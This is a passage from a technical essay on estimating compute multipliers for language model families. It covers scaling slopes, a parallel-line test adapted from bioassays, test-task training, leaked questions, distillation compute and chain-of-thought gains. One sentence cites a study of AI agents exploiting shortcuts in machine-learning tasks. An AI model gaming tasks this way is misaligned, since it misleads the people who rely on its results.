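The 1.9 is an estimate of the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable. On logarithmic axes, the loss above 1.9 falls in a straight line as compute grows, and α is the steepness of that line. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

When the remaining loss (L − 1.9) was 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a remaining loss of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 3.7. The slope formula gives nearly the same growth. With the LSTM as the reference, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. The transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach a remaining loss of 2.5 as to reach 3.4, and 27^0.39 is about 3.6.

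Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these lines far beyond their experiments. Their largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP under the 6ND rule. They estimate a gap of about 77× at 2017 compute levels, and at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP they attribute 352× to the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone. They estimate that all the improvements they considered gave 3,360× by 2023. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, while holding the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, lowers this estimate to 485× or raises it to 35,860×. They also say that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning. The experiments are good evidence that the gap grows with scale, but the 2023 figures are highly uncertain.

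Most of the other changes they tested looked independent of scale. The retro transformer lacks four later improvements, which changed the activation function, the encoding of word order, the placement and type of normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), and the learning-rate schedule. Together they were worth only 1.33×. The small difference in exponents would raise that by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, or less than twofold over a millionfold increase. Switching between two common optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters during training, also left the slope nearly unchanged. The team didn't run scaling experiments for each of the four changes separately, so opposite effects on the slope could in principle have cancelled out.

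Dividing compute differently between parameters and training tokens bends a family's curve instead of tilting it, so two families with the same architecture and data can have different curves. Developers once followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, and later the Chinchilla study's advice to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas that the efficiency gap between the two policies first narrows and then widens as compute grows.

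The choice of reference can also determine whether the multiplier grows over time. In one of the paper's examples, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers is trained with more compute each year. Their multiplier grows by about 63% a year when the reference is LSTMs, but stays at about 2 when it is ordinary dense transformers.

### The case for roughly shared slopes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, so the LSTM result doesn't show that two current families must have different slopes. Polo and colleagues assumed shared slopes in Sloth, and their predictions compared well with those of more flexible laws.

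Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, offer broader evidence. They collected losses for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws of the form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

All five fitted constants differed widely between families, but they tend to move together, so the differences are weaker evidence against shared slopes than they appear. Families with a larger A usually have a larger α, and the two differences partly cancel over the range of sizes that developers train. Three principal components captured 99.49% of the variation in the five constants.

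Choshen and colleagues then tested whether the effect of size estimated for one family could be reused for another. They took A and α from an earlier study and fitted only the other three constants to the new family. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%. The reused values worked for most models, but not for T5-Pile, which has a different architecture.

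The results for OPT were much worse. The error for the 175-billion-parameter model was 37% when the estimate started from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion. A wrong slope would produce this pattern, because its effect grows with the distance from the known model.

Whether these predictions are accurate enough depends on their use. Choshen and colleagues consider 4% about the best error one can typically expect, partly because retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Predictions with errors of up to 20% can still be useful for choosing between training methods. Estimates of equivalent compute are far more sensitive to errors in loss. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues found, where ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%, a 1% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 20% in compute, and a 4%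 error to a factor of more than two. Two families' slopes can therefore be too different for a constant compute multiplier even when they are similar enough to forecast loss.

Slopes also depend on what the test measures. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers on three datasets, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and compared how quickly loss fell on different groups of MMLU questions. Models trained on Common Pile, a collection of permissively licensed text, were 29% behind on humanities relative to science and technical subjects at the smallest budget, and within 5% at the largest. Models trained on DCLM's filtered web text went from 21% behind to 12% behind. If the two sets of models had parallel lines on both groups of questions, the gap would have closed at the same rate for both sets, so their lines can be parallel on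 at most one group. A multiplier that is constant on one test may therefore change with compute on another.

It is reasonable to start by assuming that transformer families with similar data and a similar division of compute have the same slope, but this assumption needs to be checked for each pair of families and each capability score.

### The parallel-line test

Biologists have long had the same problem when they measure the strength of vaccines and hormones. They often can't measure the active ingredient directly, so they compare the product with a standard preparation of known strength. They give both at several doses and plot the response against the logarithm of the dose. If the product acts like a diluted or concentrated copy of the standard, its line runs parallel to the standard's. The horizontal distance between the lines then gives the product's relative potency, which is the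 dose of the standard that has the same effect as one unit of it.

Compute corresponds to the dose, the reference family to the standard, and the compute multiplier to the relative potency. The main difference is that a vaccine and its standard usually contain the same active ingredient, so biologists have a reason to expect parallel lines, and that reason doesn't apply to two model families.

The US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, requires laboratories to check for parallel lines first. Under its chapter *1034 Analysis of Biological Assays*, if a sample fails, the laboratory reports "Fails Sample Suitability" and gives no potency. If the sample passes, the laboratory fits it and the standard together, using a model that constrains their lines to be parallel. S-shaped curves must match in every feature, including their upper and lower limits, except horizontal position.

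The oldest kind of check is a significance test. For two slopes with standard errors σ_f and σ_g, *Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* uses:

z = |w_g − w_f| / √(σ_g² + σ_f²)

If z is above 1.96, the lines count as non-parallel. Held and colleagues apply a similar rule and interpret a difference in slopes only if it is statistically significant. This helps avoid mistaking noise for a real difference, but a non-significant difference doesn't establish that the slopes are equal.

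Hauck, Capen and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing Parallelism Prior to Determining Relative Potency*, explain why a committee revising the Pharmacopeia unanimously rejected its existing test for parallelism. A very precise experiment could fail because of a trivial difference in slope, while an imprecise one could pass because its errors were too large to reveal a serious difference. Gundlach and colleagues' two transformers illustrate the first problem. Their exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, have such small standard errors that the lines would fail a significance test for parallelism, although the multiplier barely changes with scale. A family with only three models illustrates the second problem, since it will pass when compared with almost any other family.

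An equivalence test avoids both problems by requiring evidence that the slopes are close. The researcher first decides how far the slope ratio w_g/w_f may be from 1, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for it. The lines count as parallel only if the whole interval lies within the limits, so data too weak to give a narrow interval fail the test. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, on a whooping-cough vaccine ingredient, describes a change from a significance test to this approach, with limits of 0.67 and 1.50. Some laboratories use a simpler rule without a confidence interval. *Harmonization of Multiple SARS-CoV-2 Reference Materials Using the WHO IS (NIBSC 20/136)* reports a rule that accepted samples only if their slope was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the standard's.

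*Parallelism in Practice* (Fleetwood, Bursa and Yellowlees, 2015) compared three tests on simulated data. The equivalence test and a chi-squared test did better on average than the traditional F-test, except when results varied considerably from one run of the assay to the next. For model families, the equivalence test is the better choice, mainly because many families are small and having little data doesn't make this test easier to pass.

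### Applying the test to model families

The limits should depend on how much drift in the multiplier the user can accept. Limits from vaccine testing are too loose for most compute comparisons, which often cover several orders of magnitude.

| Allowed slope ratio | Largest drift in the multiplier over a tenfold range of compute | Over a thousandfold range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 to 1.06 | 1.15× | 1.5× |
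| 0.80 to 1.25 | 1.8× | 5.6× |
| 0.67 to 1.50 | 3.2× | 32× |

The widest limits would accept even the LSTM and the modern transformer, whose slope ratio is 1.39.

With the limits set, the procedure is:

1. Score several models from each family on the same tests, under the same protocol, over ranges of compute that overlap as far as possible.
2. Fit a separate line to each family and calculate the slope ratio with its 90% interval.
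3. If the interval lies within the limits, refit both families with a common slope w and separate intercepts. The multiplier is then 10^((b_g − b_f)/w).
4. If it doesn't, report the multiplier only at stated levels of compute.

Llama-2 is a poor candidate for this test. A regression on Meta's own MMLU scores for the four models gives a slope of about 23 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 90% interval from 16 to 30. Even if another family had exactly the same slope, known without error, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.77 to 1.42, which extends beyond the limits of 0.80 and 1.25. The data of Ruan and colleagues omit the 34B model, and without it the interval for the slope runs from 1 to 44, so the test would be uninformative.

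More model sizes and a wider range of compute make the estimate of a family's slope much more precise. With Qwen1.5's seven models, which span a 180-fold range of compute, we can estimate its MMLU slope to within roughly 10%. Choshen and colleagues recommend at least five models for a reliable scaling law and found that one odd model can spoil a fit, so five is a sensible minimum for each family here too.

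Families that fail the test can still be compared at specific points. When two dose lines aren't parallel, toxicologists compare the doses that kill a stated share of the insects, such as half. Similarly, a recipe's multiplier can be given as 4 at 10²³ FLOP and 6.3 at 10²⁴. A model with no published siblings, such as GPT-4, has no slope to test, so a multiplier would describe only that model even if OpenAI disclosed its training compute.

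## When models were trained on different data

Two families can use the same architecture and amount of compute and still score differently because they were trained on different text. The reference curve converts any gain in score into extra compute, whatever caused the gain. The table separates four causes of these gains.

| What is different about the data | Does the higher equivalent reflect real ability? | Effect on the compute multiplier |
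|---|---|---|
| Better general text | Yes | Rises, and rightly so |
| Text that resembles the tests | Partly, on tasks of the same kind | Too high for other tasks |
| Leaked test questions | No | Too high |
| Text from another model | Usually, unless it also resembles the tests | Too high if the count omits the other model's compute |

Better general text can raise scores a lot. In open-sci-ref, changing only the dataset raised a 1.7B model's average score from 0.50 to 0.57. The other three causes need more care, and in practice they are hard to tell apart from better text.

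### Practice on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the tests during training. A developer might add instruction data to the pretraining text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or pick the data mixture whose trial models do best on benchmarks. None of this requires the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons.

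They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and known token counts, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. They then fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks the point where scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

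The advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Llama-2 gains about 26 points on MMLU for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 7-point advantage is equivalent to nearly doubling Llama-2's compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next trained all 56 models on the same task data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. They trained each model for three passes through the data, which took very little compute compared with pretraining. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both tests.

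An insignificant difference doesn't prove equality, but a second experiment supports the explanation. The team trained copies of all but the smallest older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The gap was much like the one between old and new models, and it disappeared after both groups received a further round of the same training.

Question format explains much of the MMLU result. MMLU questions normally list four options, and the model picks one. In the alternative "cloze" format, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on MMLU with cloze questions. They also had none on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze questions, but a large gap appeared when the team rewrote both tests in MMLU's format. So the newer models were better at answering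 multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model that has practised on many school mathematics problems has presumably learned some mathematics. Training the older models on 600,000 problems may have taught them the same skill instead of revealing one they already had. The experiment shows that a modest amount of task data can produce the newer models' advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage isn't real. The advantage should count when choosing a model for school mathematics, but not when judging how well a training recipe uses compute in general.

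Before the extra training, Qwen1.5 beat Llama-2 and Pythia at every level of compute, but afterwards the three families followed very similar trends. Qwen1.5's pretraining text includes instruction data, so practice on the task probably explains much of its smallest model's multiplier of about 8 on MMLU against the Llama-2 line.

The adjustment also changed the rankings of individual models. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, with a largest move of 21, and an average of 4.8 places on MMLU, with a largest move of 16. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much the best accuracy at each level of compute had risen since November 2023, and found that the rise was a sixth as large after the adjustment.

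There was still some progress that a comparison at equal training compute doesn't measure. Llama-3 8B takes much less compute to run than Llama-2 70B, which had similar training compute, yet it performed about as well. It did so even though it was trained on far more text than is compute-efficient for its size.

Practice on the task also lowers the compute at which a curve starts to rise. The older models began to score above guessing on MMLU at about 10²² FLOP without practice, and at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after 64,000 practice examples. With that practice, a straight line in log compute explained 95% of the variation in their accuracy, up from 63%. A family like Pythia, whose MMLU scores without practice are useless for a reference curve, could therefore serve as a reference if all the models had the same practice first.

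Better text can be hard to distinguish from text that resembles benchmarks. DCLM, one of the best datasets in open-sci-ref, was built with a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that "higher quality" datasets often do well partly because they contain more task data. Some developers openly aim for this. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

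### Giving every model the same preparation

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), a follow-up first released in July 2025, turned the adjustment into a general testing method. The researchers used 61 models from six families, with at most 14 billion parameters each, and 24 benchmarks that come with training data. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 tuned models, and compared their rankings with those of the original models.

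Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had looked like an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

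After the equal preparation, a single number for each model's ability, its score on the first principal component, explained 86% of the variation across all the models and 93% within a single family. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark results may reflect how much practice each model had on each task. If so, a model's apparent mix of strengths comes partly from its developer's choice of data.

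The range of models can't explain the rise in agreement, since the same 61 models were used before and after, but the selection of benchmarks may have contributed. The team excluded six benchmarks for anomalies during tuning, such as a failure to improve more than 20% of the models, and this favours benchmarks on which tuning works.

Unlike ordinary testing, the method measures how well a model can do after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Potential is the right quantity for choosing a base model to adapt or judging a pretraining recipe, but it doesn't describe how a released model performs without further training.

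### Leaked questions

A leaked question has a simpler effect. If a model has memorised a share q of the test and would otherwise have accuracy A, its measured accuracy is:

A′ = q + (1 − q)A

If a model's true accuracy is 60% and a tenth of the questions leaked into its training data, its measured accuracy is 64%. On Llama-2's MMLU curve, the extra 4 points raise its equivalent compute by about 40%, and none of that increase would carry over to new questions.

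Test material that leaks into training data is difficult to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites earlier work showing that training text may include the test itself, a paraphrase that string matching would miss, or a dataset derived from the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check requires access to the training data, which is unavailable for most commercial models.

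Ruan and colleagues list leaks among the problems that their method doesn't account for. For the models of 2023 and 2024, training on the task was probably a bigger problem than leaks. If newer models had memorised the answers to ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they should also have had an advantage on cloze questions, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no significant advantage. This evidence is indirect and concerns averages, so an individual model may still have memorised the answers.

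### Phi and text from other models

When Ruan and colleagues plotted general capability against training compute, most models followed a clear pattern, but Microsoft's Phi models were far above it. They think this is probably because Phi's training data included text generated by other models, and the compute used to produce that text wasn't counted. Their table of results suggests this is only part of the explanation.

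| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | XWinograd | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 43.9 | 63.8 | 51.1 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 25.3 | 63.6 | 53.6 | not available |
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 43.8 | 77.7 | 75.5 | 12.8 |

On MMLU, phi-1.5 matches Llama-2 7B with 1/72 of the compute. On HellaSwag, it only matches Falcon-RW-1B, a small model trained on web text with less than twice phi-1.5's compute. On XWinograd, it scores barely above chance.

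Phi-1.5's gains are concentrated in exam questions and code, whereas data that were better in every respect should have helped on all these tests. Its weakness outside English suggests that it trained on little text in other languages. Its high equivalent compute on MMLU probably reflects a combination of useful knowledge, familiarity with exam-like questions and help from a stronger model. The scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

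Generating the training text is unlikely to account for the whole factor of 72 on its own. Phi-1.5 trained on 150 billion tokens. A model with N active parameters uses roughly 2N operations to generate each token, so bringing Phi-1.5's total compute up to that of Llama-2 7B would have required a model with about 280 billion active parameters to generate all of those tokens afresh. Repeated passes over the same text would reduce the compute needed for generation, while discarded drafts would increase it.

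### Counting the teacher's compute

The model that supplies the training text is usually called the teacher, and the model that learns from it the student. A fuller count of the student's compute is:

C_total = 6·N_s·D + 2·N_t·T + s·C_t

The first term is the compute used to train the student, which has N_s parameters, on D tokens. The second is the compute used to generate T tokens, including discarded ones, with a teacher that uses N_t parameters per token. C_t is the compute used to train the teacher, and s, between 0 and 1, is the share of C_t counted toward this student.

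Suppose the model from the earlier worked example, whose equivalent compute is 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, had a teacher model with 100 billion parameters. The teacher was trained on 2 trillion tokens and generated 200 billion tokens for the student.

| What the count includes | Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.05 × 10²³ | 4.0 |
| Also the generation of text | 1.45 × 10²³ | 2.9 |
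| Also all of the teacher's training | 1.35 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |

The appropriate multiplier depends on its use. A developer who already has access to the teacher needs only the compute to generate the data and train the student, so the multiplier is 2.9. A developer without a teacher would also have to train one, so the multiplier is 0.3. When a teacher serves many students, it is reasonable to assign each student a share s of the teacher's training compute, but there is no obviously correct way to choose s. It is best to state s explicitly or give the multiplier at both extremes.

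Distillation can take more compute than generating text. In one common form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, so the teacher has to process all of the student's training text. Unless the developer stores and reuses the results, T equals D, and running the teacher takes N_t/(3N_s) times as much compute as training the student. For a 100-billion-parameter teacher and a 3.5-billion-parameter student, this ratio is almost ten.

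Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI leave distilled models out of their estimates of progress, which makes sense because a distilled model's published compute covers only the student. Its high score would look like an improvement in training recipes, although some of it came from the compute spent on the teacher. Developers rarely publish enough about the teacher to work out its contribution, so dropping the model is safer than guessing. However, this makes the sample smaller and less representative, because distillation is common among small models.

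*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes that last point when it introduces Celerity, a model family from the chip company Cerebras. It observes that developers usually distil small models for everyday use from a teacher model instead of training them from scratch on very large amounts of text, and that the teacher's size affects how much compute it uses to generate text. It estimates that training on 234 tokens per parameter instead of 20 gives the same loss with 62% fewer parameters, but takes 67% more training compute. If a teacher generates a lot of text, making it smaller in this way could save at least as much compute as the extra training uses.

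Bergsma and colleagues add that most developers now finish training on data from the benchmarks' own training sets, or on special mathematics, code or instruction data, which makes evaluation problematic. They avoided targeting benchmarks and offer Celerity as a comparison for models trained without such a final phase. Celerity had the best average accuracy on seven common tests for its compute among the open models they compared, up to its largest training budget.

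Celerity would make a good reference family in several respects. It has five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, public training data, and a fixed number of tokens per parameter within each of its three series. But that data emphasises educational material, mathematics and code, which favours some tests over others. Its largest model was also trained with only about a quarter of Llama-2 7B's compute, which is too little for most current comparisons.

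### Specialist code models

The effect of training data is easiest to see in specialist models, because their developers deliberately changed the data mixture. DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-Coder family mainly on code, and Meta made CodeLlama by continuing to train Llama-2, also mainly on code. The scores come from the table that Ruan and colleagues compiled.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | HumanEval | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
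|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 12.8 | 77.7 | 74.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.06 × 10²³ | 33.5 | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.0 × 10²² | 47.6 | 53.5 | 58.1 |

DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B used slightly less compute than Llama-2 7B but scores well above Llama-2 70B's 29.9% on HumanEval, so its Llama-2 equivalent for code is more than ten times its actual compute. On commonsense reasoning, it scores far below Llama-2 7B. Both results reflect real ability, but an equivalent based on their average would describe neither ability accurately. CodeLlama shows that the data mixture causes this trade-off, because it is Llama-2 with further training, mostly on code. That training used 26% more compute, more than doubled the HumanEval score, and lowered the HellaSwag score by 17 points.

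Specialised training data can change how quickly performance improves with compute, as well as how high it is at a given amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues predicted each family's gain on GSM8K from chain-of-thought prompting as a function of the family's own compute. DeepSeek-Coder starts to benefit at less compute than families with ordinary training data, but its gain then rises more slowly. Phi shows the same pattern and starts to benefit at even less compute.

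The fitted weights may explain this. The formula for chain of thought gives much more weight to HumanEval and MMLU than the formula for direct answers does. Small DeepSeek-Coder models already do well on HumanEval, which would help them at low compute, while their narrower knowledge could limit their gains as compute increases. Ruan and colleagues don't test this explanation and conclude only that pretraining data affect how models scale. Whatever the reason, a multiplier for DeepSeek-Coder on this task would fall as compute increases, so a value from its small models shouldn't be applied to larger ones.

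### How the effect of data compares with architecture

Released families differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much of a difference is due to data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied the pretraining data, tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length and optimisation settings one at a time. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from their own models and some from models that others had released.

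They didn't plot loss against compute. Instead, they plotted a model's loss on test answers against its loss on general text and fitted a curve to each training setup:

L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses that the setup could reach, and K and κ describe the shape of the curve. If a change leaves a model on the same curve, it only affects how far along the curve the model gets with a given amount of compute. Moving the model to another curve changes how well it does on the tests at a given loss on general text.

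Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it only slightly. The other factors had a negligible effect. The architectures included ordinary transformers and Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of referring back to all earlier text. The table shows the average test loss (lower is better) for pairs of models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens.

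| Pretraining data | Mamba | Llama architecture |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted parts) | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching datasets changes the average by up to 0.87, while switching architectures changes it by at most 0.16. The best dataset also depends on the test. Mamba models trained on C4 have a slightly lower loss on HellaSwag than those trained on FineWeb-Edu (2.94 against 3.01), but a much higher loss on MMLU (5.04 against 2.14).

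This is consistent with the finding of Gundlach and colleagues that transformers improve relative to LSTMs as compute grows. Their result concerns how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, which can depend a great deal on architecture. The curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues start from the loss a model has already reached. Together, the results imply that a compute multiplier measured on loss should carry over to benchmarks when both models learned from the same data. It may not carry over when the data differ, because the same loss can then correspond to different benchmark scores.

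The main limit is scale, since the team's own models had only about 420 million parameters. The released models extend the comparison, but some released transformers deviated from the team's curves even when trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, a design choice in which the model uses the same parameters to read and predict tokens. So architecture sometimes matters, even if data matter more in these experiments.

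### Checking an equivalent for data effects

Testing on fresh questions is the most direct check for leaks. The questions should date from after the developers collected their training data, and the reference models have to answer them too, so that the new test has its own reference curve. If a model's equivalent compute is much lower on the fresh test than on an older test of the same skill and difficulty, leaked questions are a likely cause. But fresh questions in a familiar format don't remove the effect of practice with that format. Asking the same questions in both multiple-choice and cloze form is a simple way to look for this effect, if the evaluator can see the model's probabilities.

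Equal task preparation corrects more thoroughly for differences in practice. The evaluator trains both the reference family and the other model on the same task data, refits the reference curve to the tuned reference models, and uses it to find the other model's new equivalent compute. Zhang and colleagues recommend making this a default part of benchmarking. It requires suitable training data and permission to train the model, so it is often impossible with closed models. The method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) needs no separate training set. It trains each model on one example from the benchmark and then applies reinforcement learning to the remaining questions. In the paper's experiments, this made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, much more similar.

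The easiest check is to leave out one benchmark at a time and recompute the equivalent, which requires only the scores. The table shows the results for phi-2 and Mistral-7B, using the seven benchmarks in Ruan and colleagues' table. To keep the calculation simple, the capability score is a plain average and the reference curve is a straight line between Llama-2 7B and 70B.

| Benchmark left out | Phi-2's equivalent (10²³ FLOP) | Mistral-7B's equivalent (10²³ FLOP) |
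|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| MMLU | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| HellaSwag | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| WinoGrande | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| XWinograd | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| HumanEval | 0.9 | 3.3 |

Mistral-7B's equivalent compute stays between 3.3 and 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP when any one benchmark is left out. Phi-2's varies fivefold, from barely above Llama-2 7B without HumanEval to above Mistral-7B without XWinograd, and its compute multiplier ranges from about 4 to 20. For a model like Phi-2, it is better to report separate equivalents for code, English and other languages than a single figure.

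If the equivalent compute doesn't change much when one benchmark is left out, that is less informative than a change would be. If a developer prepared a model for multiple-choice questions in general, and most of the benchmarks use them, leaving out any one benchmark will hardly affect the result. Leaving out all the benchmarks of one format is a better test for that kind of preparation.

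## When models differ in post-training and in compute used to answer

The horizontal axis of a Llama-2 reference curve shows only pretraining compute. A current model's score also depends on instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, how long the model reasons before it answers, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. The curve converts the benefit of all of these into extra pretraining compute, as it does with differences in training data.

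These differences mattered less in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most language models. That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ruan and colleagues had counted only pretraining tokens, even for the instruction-tuned models in their agent experiments, because the remaining tokens were usually a small fraction of the total and hard to estimate.

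Most developers say little about how they train reasoning models, but DeepSeek has said more about R1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20% of its base model's pretraining compute. This is about 70% of the compute Meta used to train Llama-2 70B, but including it would lower R1's compute multiplier by only about 17%. The larger problem is that reinforcement learning can raise the score by far more than 20% extra compute would.

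### One model, three ways of answering

Ruan and colleagues tested base models on the GSM8K mathematics problems in three ways, without changing any parameters.

- With plain prompting, the model saw a few solved problems and then gave its answer directly.
- With chain of thought, it saw eight examples with written-out reasoning and wrote out its own before answering.
- With a vote, known as self-consistency, it wrote five chains of thought with some randomness, and the most common final answer counted.

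The baseline for the vote was a single randomly sampled chain of thought, so randomness affected both sides of the comparison. Chain of thought helped strong models much more than weak ones. The vote also helped stronger models more, but the difference was smaller.

If the reference family always answers directly, the other model's equivalent compute depends on how that model answers. The table uses the formulas Ruan and colleagues fitted for direct answers and chain of thought. The scores are predicted log-odds, so a model with a score of 0 should solve about half the problems.

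| Model | Score, direct answer | Score, chain of thought | Equivalent of the chain-of-thought score on the direct-answer curve (FLOP) | Increase over the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −2.7 | −1.6 | 8 × 10²³ | 9× |
| Llama-2 70B | −1.6 | 0.4 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 70× |
| phi-2 | −1.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 220× |

Llama-2 70B took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train however we prompt it, but here its equivalent compute appears to be 70 times as much. The two largest figures come from extrapolating the direct-answer line far beyond the Llama-2 models, so they are only a sign that something has gone wrong. When phi-2 and the reference family both use chain of thought, phi-2's equivalent compute is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in the table.

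### The compute-equivalent gain

The last column of the table is an example of what Davidson and colleagues call the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit of an enhancement such as chain of thought. This is the reference-family method applied to one enhancement, with the unenhanced models as the reference family. They note that the gain is therefore relative to a model family. Ideally, all the models would also split their training compute optimally between parameters and training tokens, but published models rarely do.

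Most of their estimates are lower bounds. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. These are some of their figures from 2023:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual and mathematical questions, none on translation | 1× |
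| Chain of thought | About 9 on two sets of mathematics problems | Up to 10× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics problems | 200× |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible programs and tests them | Over 10 on HumanEval | 80× |
| InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 on human preference, none on many language tests | 1× |

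A gain of 26 is equivalent to training the model with 26 times as much compute. It can't be compared directly with the 200-fold increase in compute per answer, because training happens once and the increase applies to every answer. The gains for Toolformer and InstructGPT came from fine-tuning that used well under 1% of the pretraining compute.

A very high gain can mean that the enhancement is powerful or that extra pretraining hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line in log compute to results for PaLM, a Google model, and Minerva, a version fine-tuned on scientific papers. For Minerva with majority voting, the gain was 1,200,000 on the MATH problems but only 6 on GSM8K. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high. The InstructGPT figure has another problem, because the training directly optimised for the human preferences the test measured.

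The gain also depends on scale. PaLM's largest model had too little training text for its size, so comparisons with it exaggerate the value of chain of thought, and newer models gave smaller gains. When the gain changes with scale, its definition also becomes ambiguous, because there are two valid ways to measure it. On the fitted Llama-2 curves, the 70B model would need about 70 times its training compute to match its own chain-of-thought score with direct answers. But the 7B model with chain of thought roughly matches the 70B model without it, so by this measure chain of thought reduces the training compute needed by only a factor of ten.

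Gains from several enhancements probably can't be multiplied together. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements help with the same task, but they had too little data to check. For tasks that only an agent can do, such as those that require running code, the gain can't be expressed as pretraining compute, because no amount of pretraining would let a model do them on its own.

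### Estimates for reasoning models

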